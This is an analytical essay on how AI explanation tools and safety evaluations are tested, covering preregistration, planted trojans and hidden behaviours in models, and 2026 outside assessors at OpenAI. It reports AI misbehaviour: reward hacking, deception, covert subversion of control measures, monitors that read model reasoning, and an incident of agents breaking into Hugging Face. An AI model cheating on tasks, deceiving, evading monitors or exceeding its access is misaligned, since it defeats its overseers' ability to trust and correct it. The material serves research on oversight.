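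The psychologists Matthew Makel and Mark Rubin disagree about these remedies in *How to tackle confirmation bias?*, an article in Delta, the news magazine of Delft University of Technology. They were discussing a 2018 physics paper from Delft that *Nature* had withdrawn. Outside experts had concluded that the researchers selected their best results without meaning to deceive. Makel recommends registered reports, adversarial collaboration and more independent evaluation. In education research, he says, measured effects are larger when the developers of a teaching programme run or pay for the evaluation. Rubin replies that preregistration "doesn't reduce bias", and only lets people see when researchers have swapped one bias for another. He puts more trust in open data and criticism from other scientists, which exposed the problem at Delft.

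Developers can do the most damage through choices that readers never see. A dated plan reveals some of those choices, although Rubin is right that filing one doesn't make anyone less attached to a theory. Criticism after publication also takes a lot of work. Delta's interviewer pointed out that the Delft case took two whistle-blowers a tremendous amount of time and effort.

According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more often find none. This is some evidence that preregistration changes what researchers report, but Hofman and colleagues warn that the people who choose to preregister may already be the careful ones. The same doubt applies to the SMOTE papers, where the only study with a registered protocol was also the only one that did not rank its own method first.

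### Can people catch a transparent model's mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds the results. It added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

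In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Two groups had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and floor area, two had a model that used eight features, and the fifth had no model. For each model, one group saw the numbers inside it (a "clear" model) and the other saw only its predictions (a "black box"). Everyone saw the same apartments, and both models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten typical ones in the test, so any difference in behaviour there had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

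For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. Then they saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers used two measures:

- simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|
- deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate of the price|

On typical apartments, a small deviation from the model's prediction was good, because the model was more accurate than the participants. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model badly overpriced them, so a large deviation was better.

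| Experiment | People | What changed | Guessing the clear two-feature model's output | Following it on typical apartments, compared with the eight-feature black box | Correcting the price of a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Easiest | No difference found | Worse with clear models (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the country | Easiest | No difference found | Worse with clear models (p < 0.001) |
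| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | Not measured | No difference found | No difference found (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Not measured | Not tested | Worse with clear models (p < 0.001), but no difference found with the warning (p = 0.996) |

People were best at predicting the output of the simple, clear model, but this did not help them notice its mistakes. In three of the four experiments, people who could see inside the model corrected its worst mistake less than those who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people studying the model's numbers overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, a sentence pointing out the unusual layout removed the difference, which supports this explanation.

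The registrations make these results easier to believe. The researchers had predicted that people would follow a simple, clear model more closely, and they reported failing to find this three times. For the model's mistakes, their first plan predicted that the groups would differ but didn't say in which direction, because they could think of reasons for either. They could not later claim to have expected clear models to do worse, so they registered that hypothesis for the second experiment and confirmed it with new participants.

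One unplanned finding from the first experiment did not replicate. People expressed more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (p < 0.001). In the second experiment, which was nearly identical apart from the prices, the difference was not significant (p = 0.30). A team that had run only the first experiment, without a plan, could have reported this difference as its main result.

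The researchers had not invented anything they were testing, so they had less reason than most developers to hope for a particular answer. Their experiments also did not include an explainer. A linear regression with its numbers displayed is much simpler than a heatmap of a neural network, and the result may not carry over to heatmaps or to expert users.

### When the subject is a model

The first apartment experiment cost $3,125 in payments to participants alone, which discourages anyone from running it twenty times and registering the version that worked. Testing an explainer on a model may take seconds and cost pennies, so a developer can run the whole study, see the result, and then file a plan that predicts it. The plan's date will be genuine even though the plan never constrained the study.

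Hofman and colleagues deal with a version of this problem in predictive modelling. Researchers in that field normally set aside some data, called the test set, and use it only once, to measure how well the finished model predicts new cases. If they look at the score, adjust the model and test it again on the same data, the score becomes too optimistic.

The choice of question also affects how accurate a model appears. In an earlier study that Hofman and colleagues describe, researchers tried to predict how often people would repost messages on social media. When they asked only whether a message would get at least ten reposts, the model was right almost 100% of the time, because very few messages do. When they asked how many reposts each message would get, the model explained about 35% of the variation. Someone who had tried both could publish only the first result.

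Their solution is a two-part form. Before training a model, the researcher records the question, the outcome to predict, the measure of success and the simpler methods for comparison. Before opening the test set, the researcher describes the finished model, reports any changes to the first part, and answers the question "Have you in any way previously accessed the test data?"

Six PhD students tried the form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one plan instead of listing options. One student decided during training that a different method of filling in missing answers would be better, but kept to the registered one. The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score were disappointing. Three described going back to the test data, which the form is meant to prevent. All six had just used the form, so even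 trained researchers may need more than a form to understand its purpose.

The question about test data also relies on researchers to answer honestly, and even an honest researcher may not know the answer. One student pointed out that researchers who use a public data set may have learned about the test cases from an earlier project or from other people's papers.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows how much a researcher can gain by trying many versions of an experiment before registering one. Michelle Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment with different models, prompts and rules for handling outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Her registration template therefore asks for the project's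 history, including how many prompts the researchers tried and which models they tested along the way. Readers need to know if researchers tried fifteen prompts, even though doing so is not misconduct.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a rule that does not rely on disclosure. The researcher registers the whole procedure and a definition of eligible models, then runs the test on the first eligible model any company releases afterwards. Nobody can have tried the procedure on that model before registration, because it did not yet exist.

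They tested the rule on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, language models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, the models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, although the second day was no more likely to have fewer. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. Whenever a combination produced a false finding on one model, they checked whether it also produced one on the next model released. It did not in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

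Thomas and colleagues had also registered their own study. On the first eligible model released, Grok 4.20, six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model stopped working. Seven is a small sample, and in the larger test over a quarter of the false findings survived the change of model. Still, their rule is much stricter than a date stamp. Developers of explainers could adopt it, although those whose explainers compute gradients or read activations would have to wait for a model with public weights.

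Researchers also depart from their plans, and registration lets readers notice the departures and judge whether they mattered. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of what language models leave out of medical answers, lists its departures in a table. The plan was to exclude empty answers, but the researchers scored GPT-5.2's as omissions. Under the original rule, five of the six models would still have shown the predicted effect, but GPT-5.2 would not have (p = 0.08). The researchers also skipped one registered check.

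### Planting an answer and hiding it

Even with a registered plan, developers can see what they expect in a heatmap. Blinding can prevent this if the person who reads the heatmaps does not know which explainer produced them. In a stricter version, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team has to find the flaw with its own explainer. The second team's answer can then be checked, because the first team knows what the flaw is.

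Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 flaws in an image classifier. Each was a trojan, meaning that a particular trigger makes the network give a particular wrong label. For example, the network might label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada. To plant this trojan, the researchers changed the labels of a small share of the training photographs. The triggers were natural objects like the fork, small pictures pasted into the photograph, or styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain.

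The researchers first tested 16 heatmap methods on photographs with a trigger pasted in, and measured how well each heatmap matched the trigger's location. Because they knew where they had put the trigger, no one had to decide whether a heatmap looked right. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector.

Casper and his colleagues then tested methods that generate new pictures to show what triggers a label. People looked at these pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Casper had helped invent the best of the existing methods, and he and his colleagues knew all 12 triggers when they ran the test.

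A later contest removed that advantage by using four other trojans in the network, which were kept secret. Five teams tried to identify the triggers by any means they liked (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*).

| Method | Spoon (network says "lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
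| TextCAVs | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Prototype Generation | Right | Right | Right | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Right | Basket | Right | Right |
| SNAFUE | Right | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The wrong guesses seem sensible, since one would expect a network to associate boxing gloves with a punching bag, and a barrel looks like a drum. A developer who judged the guesses by how plausible they seemed would probably have accepted both.

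Casper, one of the organisers, had helped to invent SNAFUE, which found only one of the four triggers. Another team modified a different method of his to make RFLA-Gen2, which found all four. Four triggers are too few to rank the methods, but because the answers were hidden, the contestants could not keep tuning their methods until they found the right answer.

### Are planted flaws too easy?

Casper and colleagues concede that real faults may not resemble trojans, and they call the task a basic sanity check. In their contest, both methods that found every trigger compared the flawed network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for instance, listed concepts that affected the flawed network but not an ordinary network trained on the same kinds of photographs. But someone looking for a natural fault usually has no clean copy for comparison.

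The same problem affects language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for testing auditing methods, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation. This gives far more known answers than four trojans, but the list of behaviours is public, so an auditor who has read it can choose from 14 options instead of searching. A blind test would need behaviours that are not on the list.

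Planting a behaviour may also leave traces that reveal it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models whose makers had planted a behaviour by training them on a narrow set of examples. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's, and the difference revealed the subject of the extra training even when both models were processing unrelated text. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the planted behaviour significantly more often than agents that could only question the model. The researchers conclude that the traces are artificially strong compared with those of ordinary training, which mixes many kinds of data, and they advise mixing unrelated examples into the training data when planting a flaw.

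*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes two measures of how natural a planted flaw is. One is how often a judge can tell the altered model's written reasoning from the original's, where 50% means the judge is guessing. The other is how many words relate to the planted behaviour when the difference in activations is translated into words, ideally none. An evaluator could apply both before the search begins and discard flaws that are too obvious.

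A success on planted flaws is therefore weaker evidence than a failure. If an explainer can't find a flaw that leaves strong traces, we have little reason to expect it to find one of the same kind that leaves fainter traces.

### Data with known correct explanations

Researchers can plant the answer in the data instead of the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* recommends this as one step in a process that begins with defining what an explanation should tell its user. It cites a study that added artificial lesions to real brain scans, so the researchers knew which parts of each scan showed the disease.

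The definition has to come first because "correct" can mean different things. Suppose that y is what the model should predict, x₂ is a measurement that has nothing to do with y, and x₁ mixes the two:

x₁ = y − x₂

The best model computes x₁ + x₂, which equals y exactly. It uses x₂ only to cancel the unwanted part of x₁. Similarly, suppose a disease and age both affect blood pressure. Age may be unrelated to who has the disease, but a good model will still use it to correct the blood pressure reading.

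LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LRP can all give credit to inputs like x₂. Doing so raises their faithfulness scores, because removing x₂ makes the model worse. This is correct for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs, but it would mislead a doctor who reads the explanation as a list of signs of disease. In the paper, Haufe and his co-authors argue that for most uses an explainer should credit only inputs that are statistically related to y. Haufe had earlier helped develop a method that meets this standard in their examples, so researchers with no such method should also help set the standard.

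According to the paper, artificial datasets can't cover everything that happens in real data and are best at showing where an explainer fails. To stop developers from designing for the test, organisers could keep the correct explanations secret, as prediction contests do with their test answers.

### The 2026 reporting templates

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a one-page form for anyone who introduces a new measure of explanation quality. The form covers what property the measure is supposed to capture, what it assumes and when it is known to fail. The most useful field for an outside evaluator is "gaming risk", which describes how an explainer could get a good score without giving better explanations.

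They fill in the form for deletion scores, which measure faithfulness by blanking out the most important pixels first. The gaming risk is that an explainer could score well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural. The example mistakenly treats a high score as good, although lower is normally better. This slip shows that the form lacks a field for which direction counts as success.

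Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that workshops adopt the form first and conferences add it to their checklists later. They report no adoption so far. The form covers the measure but not the study, so a developer could complete it perfectly and still report only the best of 18 settings.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers AI evaluations in general and is further along. Its system automatically collects published information and displays it on a public site of the same name (EvalEval Coalition, 2026), which accepts corrections. At the time of the paper, the site held about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks. Its field for a preregistration link was empty for every benchmark.

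Some people may still preregister, since the field seems to depend on them supplying the link and the system was new. It is harder to excuse that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers none. Ghosh and colleagues also found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of all combinations of model and benchmark, so readers can seldom compare a developer's figure with anyone else's.

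Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer another protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval v1.0*. Developers can now choose from several such protocols, but there is little sign that many developers use any of them.

### A protocol for testing a new explainer

Suppose a laboratory has invented a heatmap method and wants to show that it helps people find out why an image classifier makes a mistake. The following plan would fit on one page.

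| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | People find the cause of a mistake more often with the new explainer than with Grad-CAM, and more often than with Integrated Gradients. |
| Hidden answers | After registration, an outside team trains 12 image classifiers. In each, one of eight small objects triggers a wrong label. The team keeps the triggers secret until all the answers are in. |
| Task | Each participant sees ten photographs that one classifier got wrong. Every photograph contains all eight objects, in random places. The participant picks the one responsible. |
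| Groups | New explainer; Grad-CAM; Integrated Gradients; placebo, which is the new explainer's heatmap for a different photograph. |
| Fixed settings | The laboratory sets up its own explainer, and the outside team sets up the other two. For each explainer, they may try 20 settings on three practice classifiers. They then submit the code, and nobody changes it. All heatmaps use the same colours. |
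| History | The laboratory lists every earlier version of the explainer and every test it has run. |
| Sample | 228 people in each group, 912 in total, assigned at random. |
| Measure | The share of people who pick the right object. |
| Analysis | The analyst compares groups A, B, C and D before learning which is which. |
| Failure | The 95% interval for the new explainer's lead over either rival includes zero or lies below it. |
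| Invalid test | More than 20% of the placebo group pick the right object. |
| Publication | The team posts the result within three months, whatever it is. |

The placebo group should guess correctly about 12.5% of the time. If it does much better, something in the photographs reveals the answer, and the other groups' scores are unreliable too.

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the laboratory hopes for 50% right answers with its explainer and expects 35% with each rival. For a 90% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs

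(1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 223 people.

Rounding up to 228 gives 19 people per classifier in each group. The target power is 90% instead of the more common 80% because the explainer has to beat two rivals. If the chance of missing each difference is 10%, the chance of missing at least one is at most 20%.

The plan has weaknesses that the laboratory should admit in advance. Pasted objects are easier to find than most natural faults. The calculation treats every answer as independent, although people who look at the same classifier see the same heatmaps. To learn whether the explainer works on other classifiers, the laboratory would need to test more of them, because adding participants would not help much.

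Suppose 105 of the 228 people with the new explainer find the trigger (46%), compared with 87 of the 228 with Grad-CAM (38%). The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 17, so the explainer has failed under this plan. Without the plan, the developers could have reported an eight-point improvement, or recruited another hundred people and analyzed the results again.

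## Outside assessors inside AI companies in 2026

An outside team can train its own image classifier and plant flaws in it, but it can't examine a company's unreleased language model unless the company gives it access. In autumn 2026, two companies gave outside teams such access. Anthropic gave staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI then signed agreements with METR and three other organisations.

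Most of this work assesses models and safety practices, not explanations. The assessors ask, for example, whether a model would secretly work against its developers. Two of the projects are relevant to the problem of developers judging their own explanations. Goodfire, a start-up, is to analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is to review tests that OpenAI uses on its own models.

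### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced the programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. The assessors are "embedded" because they work inside the company with some of the same resources as its researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for each assessor.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
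|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months for a team of six, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and contact with researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | A place for its researchers, who use Goodfire's own analysis platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
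| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |

OpenAI wants outsiders to test specific safety claims. In September, it defined a safety claim as an assertion about a model that evidence can test, and said each claim should come with its conditions, assumptions and limits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One claim Apollo is to assess is that, during internal use, models have not tried to undermine the methods that keep them under control (subversion). A single clear attempt in the records would refute this claim.

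Another of Apollo's claims is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. This is close to a claim about explanations, because it depends partly on whether the model's written reasoning is faithful. A monitor that reads this reasoning can catch a plot only if the model writes down what it is actually doing.

### What the public will be able to read

Under the arrangement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports. Apollo says this can include evidence behind its conclusions, but that OpenAI can't demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal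 limits its conclusions. The paper calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement.

Publication may also be delayed. The principles that OpenAI published in September give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, and its November protocols include a disclosure period. Such delays are normal for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. But a company can then announce that it has already fixed the problem, and readers must rely on that claim unless the assessor tests the repaired model.

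Redaction is a particular problem for explanations because it can prevent readers from testing them. Huang and colleagues could re-test OpenAI's neuron labels because the labels and the model were public. If an assessor reported that an unreleased model recognises when someone is testing it, and OpenAI removed the prompts and activations behind that statement, readers would have a plausible claim they couldn't check. They couldn't find out whether the assessor's tool would have produced the same statement for a copy of the model with random weights.

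### Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests

Transluce's role is the closest to an outside check on developer-led evaluation. On 13 November, Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have access for six weeks from early December. They may read the models' raw written reasoning, selected alignment tests that OpenAI has not published, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They may also run some of their own tests on the models. This gives them more evidence than DARPA's evaluator had when it scored the design of studies.

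An invented example shows why transcripts matter. Suppose one of OpenAI's tests searches 1,000 transcripts for deception and flags ten, all correctly. The published result would be a reassuring 1%. Transluce picks 200 of the other 990 at random, reads them, and finds four more cases. That is 2% of the sample, so the test probably missed about

0.02 × 990 ≈ 20 cases,

and caught only about ten out of 30. Four cases are few, and the 95% interval runs from roughly five missed cases to 50. But even the lower figure would mean that the test had missed a third of the deception, which nobody could have learned from the score.

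OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part in this review, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. If the tests Transluce sees are better than the others, a favourable report will not apply to those others. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

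Transluce controls the wording of its report, subject to redactions, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a test worked on released models and failed on an internal one, Transluce could not describe the failure in the public report. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also complain to the committee directly.

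Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. The two organisations plan to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Even without a fee, a non-profit that hopes for wider access later has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

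Anthropic was the first of the two companies to pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with his own promise.

On 12 September, Altman promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow assignments and that none can read the company's internal messages. She also objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, who she says "help you find your blind spots".

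Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other employees working on safety, so he has a grievance as well as first-hand knowledge. Koch (2026), whose work includes helping AI whistleblowers, responded to the firings by arguing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that self-policing is dangerous.

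OpenAI disputes much of this. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says they get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. It also said that it expects to deepen these relationships and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. However, a new standard called AEF-1 already sets out operating conditions for outside evaluators, and Transluce plans to use it to document the terms of its pilot. OpenAI is correct that the practice of embedding assessors is unsettled.

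A dispute with Apollo followed in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo cannot answer most of the questions it announced in November, which cover evaluations and internal use as well as training. OpenAI had divided the work into two stages, so the two sides may partly be describing different ones. Apollo complained in public within three weeks of the announcement, which shows that it can exercise its right to discuss the limits of its work.

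Mowshowitz takes a view between the critics and the company. He welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and with credible assessors, but he says they fall short of Altman's promise.

### The conditions for independence, applied to Goodfire

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. The letter asks companies to give evaluators protection from retaliation and access like that of senior employees, and it lists conditions for independence. The signatories include leaders of Transluce and other evaluation groups, who would benefit if companies had to admit more evaluators on better terms. The conditions are still sensible, though they are hard to apply to Goodfire.

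Goodfire studies the internals of AI models and sells Silico, a platform for doing so. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as Anthropic-backed and reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with it several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz relays the report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

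| Condition in the letter | How Goodfire compares |
|---|---|
| No leading AI company owns or governs the evaluator | Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, is a backer. An investor need not have control, so this depends on the size and terms of its stake. |
| The evaluator has no other significant business with such companies | Goodfire will use its commercial platform at OpenAI, and has discussed an acquisition or partnership. |
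| No payment or other reward depends on the findings | A future sale would be worth far more than any fee, and OpenAI might lose interest in a start-up that had embarrassed it. |
| The evaluator has full editorial control | Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. |
| The company uses several evaluators and lets them disagree openly | OpenAI chose four, but Goodfire is the one whose assignment centres on model internals. |

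None of this proves that Goodfire would bias a result. Turning down a buyer is some evidence that it doesn't depend on pleasing OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols also require conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually means that auditors must wait before taking a job with the company they audited. But the ties are close enough that Goodfire does not clearly meet the letter's standard. Anthropic's stake and the possible sale to OpenAI might push Goodfire in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect the two conflicts of interest to cancel out.

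Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The stated aims, which are to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment, support his view. A company can reasonably hire specialists to do that. The arrangement would be misleading only if OpenAI later cited their work as an independent assessment of its models.

### Who checks the assessor's explainer?

The letter's specific conditions concern an evaluator's ties to AI companies, but Goodfire also has a stake in its own methods. If its platform appears to uncover something important inside OpenAI's models, that is good advertising for Goodfire. This gives Goodfire a reason to believe what its platform reports, though no reason to flatter OpenAI, and it might even make Goodfire keener to find problems. Goodfire is independent of OpenAI in the sense that it did not build the models, but it is in the same position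 as any other developer when it evaluates its own explainers.

Goodfire has people who know the dangers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Cammarata helped create OpenAI's automatic neuron labels. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the study showing how often those labels failed, also co-wrote a recent Goodfire paper. Both are named on Goodfire research papers, so the company has heard the objections, but Pafla and colleagues also knew about confirmation bias and still caught themselves showing it.

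Some of Goodfire's claims are easier to check than others. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's researchers built probes to detect the signal. If a probe raises an alarm, someone can read the transcript and see whether the model cheated. The alarm can't establish the title's claim that models know they are cheating. Šekrst and Geld's objection to descriptions of activations applies here too, since the signal may reflect the kind of task and not any knowledge of cheating.

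Other claims suggest a repair, and trying it tests the claim further. Ai2, a non-profit institute that releases its models with their training data and code, described such a case in September 2026. Goodfire used these open materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then tried targeted fixes. If removing the suspected examples and retraining had changed nothing, that would have counted against the explanation. A successful repair is weaker evidence than it looks, because the removed examples may have shared some other feature that was the real cause. Removing the same number of randomly chosen examples would be a useful control.

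Because Ai2's materials are open, a sceptic can repeat Goodfire's analysis with a different tool. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with an unfinished OpenAI model. OpenAI's researchers are therefore best placed to check Goodfire's explanations of such models, and they are also the main audience for those explanations. They have a strong reason to want debugging advice that works, and will notice if it doesn't, but they have less reason to question an explanation that implies training is going well.

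OpenAI could already run a blind test in which METR or Transluce plants a behaviour in a copy of a model and Goodfire tries to find it. Someone should also attempt the search using only transcripts, since tools for reading activations added nothing to transcripts in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. The test would take far less effort than the assessment itself, and OpenAI could publish the result without revealing anything about its real models.

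### Can a company grade its own product?

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that the builders of AI systems "cannot credibly evaluate their own products", for the same reasons that companies can't audit their own accounts and drug firms can't approve their own drugs. Self-evaluations aren't necessarily wrong, and they praise several companies' as sophisticated and transparent, but they say the public still can't rely on them when the evaluator and the evaluated are the same. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning in *strengthening safety with external testing*, where it gives protection against self-confirmation as a reason to bring in other people.

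The comparison with auditing supports outside assessors only up to a point. Companies pay their outside auditors, so payment alone can't disqualify an assessor. Auditors' work is credible because the law requires the audit, entitles them to see the books and punishes them if they sign false accounts. The assessors at OpenAI, by contrast, work under contracts that the company negotiated. Auditors can also ask a bank to confirm that a company's money is there, while someone who checks an explanation of a language model usually has no comparable outside source to check it against.

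Drug firms usually run their own trials, and a regulator then reviews the plan and the data. AI developers could likewise test their own explanations, provided they register a protocol and an outsider can inspect everything afterwards. Transluce's review is a small step towards this arrangement.

Goldfarb and colleagues also illustrate how hard the problem is to escape. Most of them work for Forum AI, which builds automated judges of AI output, so their paper is a developer's evaluation of its own product. They report that the judges agree well with experts and beat ordinary models. They took some precautions, such as testing on cases they had set aside and fixing the standards before tuning the judges. They keep their test sets private so that AI companies can't train for them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the evaluation exactly.

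Outside evaluators know less about a model than its developer does. Defenders of self-evaluation can object to outside evaluation on these grounds, but this may be a reason to help outsiders instead of doing without them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) draws that conclusion. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before then, and that the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model can't assess. It argues that testing the final version could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

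However, more access also makes assessors more dependent on the company. An assessor that needs a company's permission to see anything may soften its criticism to be invited back. The letter proposes protecting evaluators from retaliation and giving them funding that continues even if their findings are unwelcome. A legal right of access would be a stronger protection, because no contract can oblige a company to renew an invitation.

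Outside assessors also have their own interests. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several studies, including a test of training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and will now judge whether OpenAI's training encourages something similar. Evaluation groups also need funding and attention, and an alarming report may attract more of both than a dull one. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the young field's science as well as its independence. The science matters too, because an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still use an explainer that doesn't work.

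### First findings

In early December 2026, the main reports from OpenAI's pilots were still to come. Transluce was about to start, and Apollo was still planning its two reports. In November, METR had reported in an assessment of Anthropic that the company was using AI to speed up model development significantly. NPR reports that this raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds its own successors. An outside evaluator has therefore been able to publish an uncomfortable finding about a leading company, but the finding was about the pace of research, not explanations of AI.

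OpenAI says its programme fulfils commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger promise.
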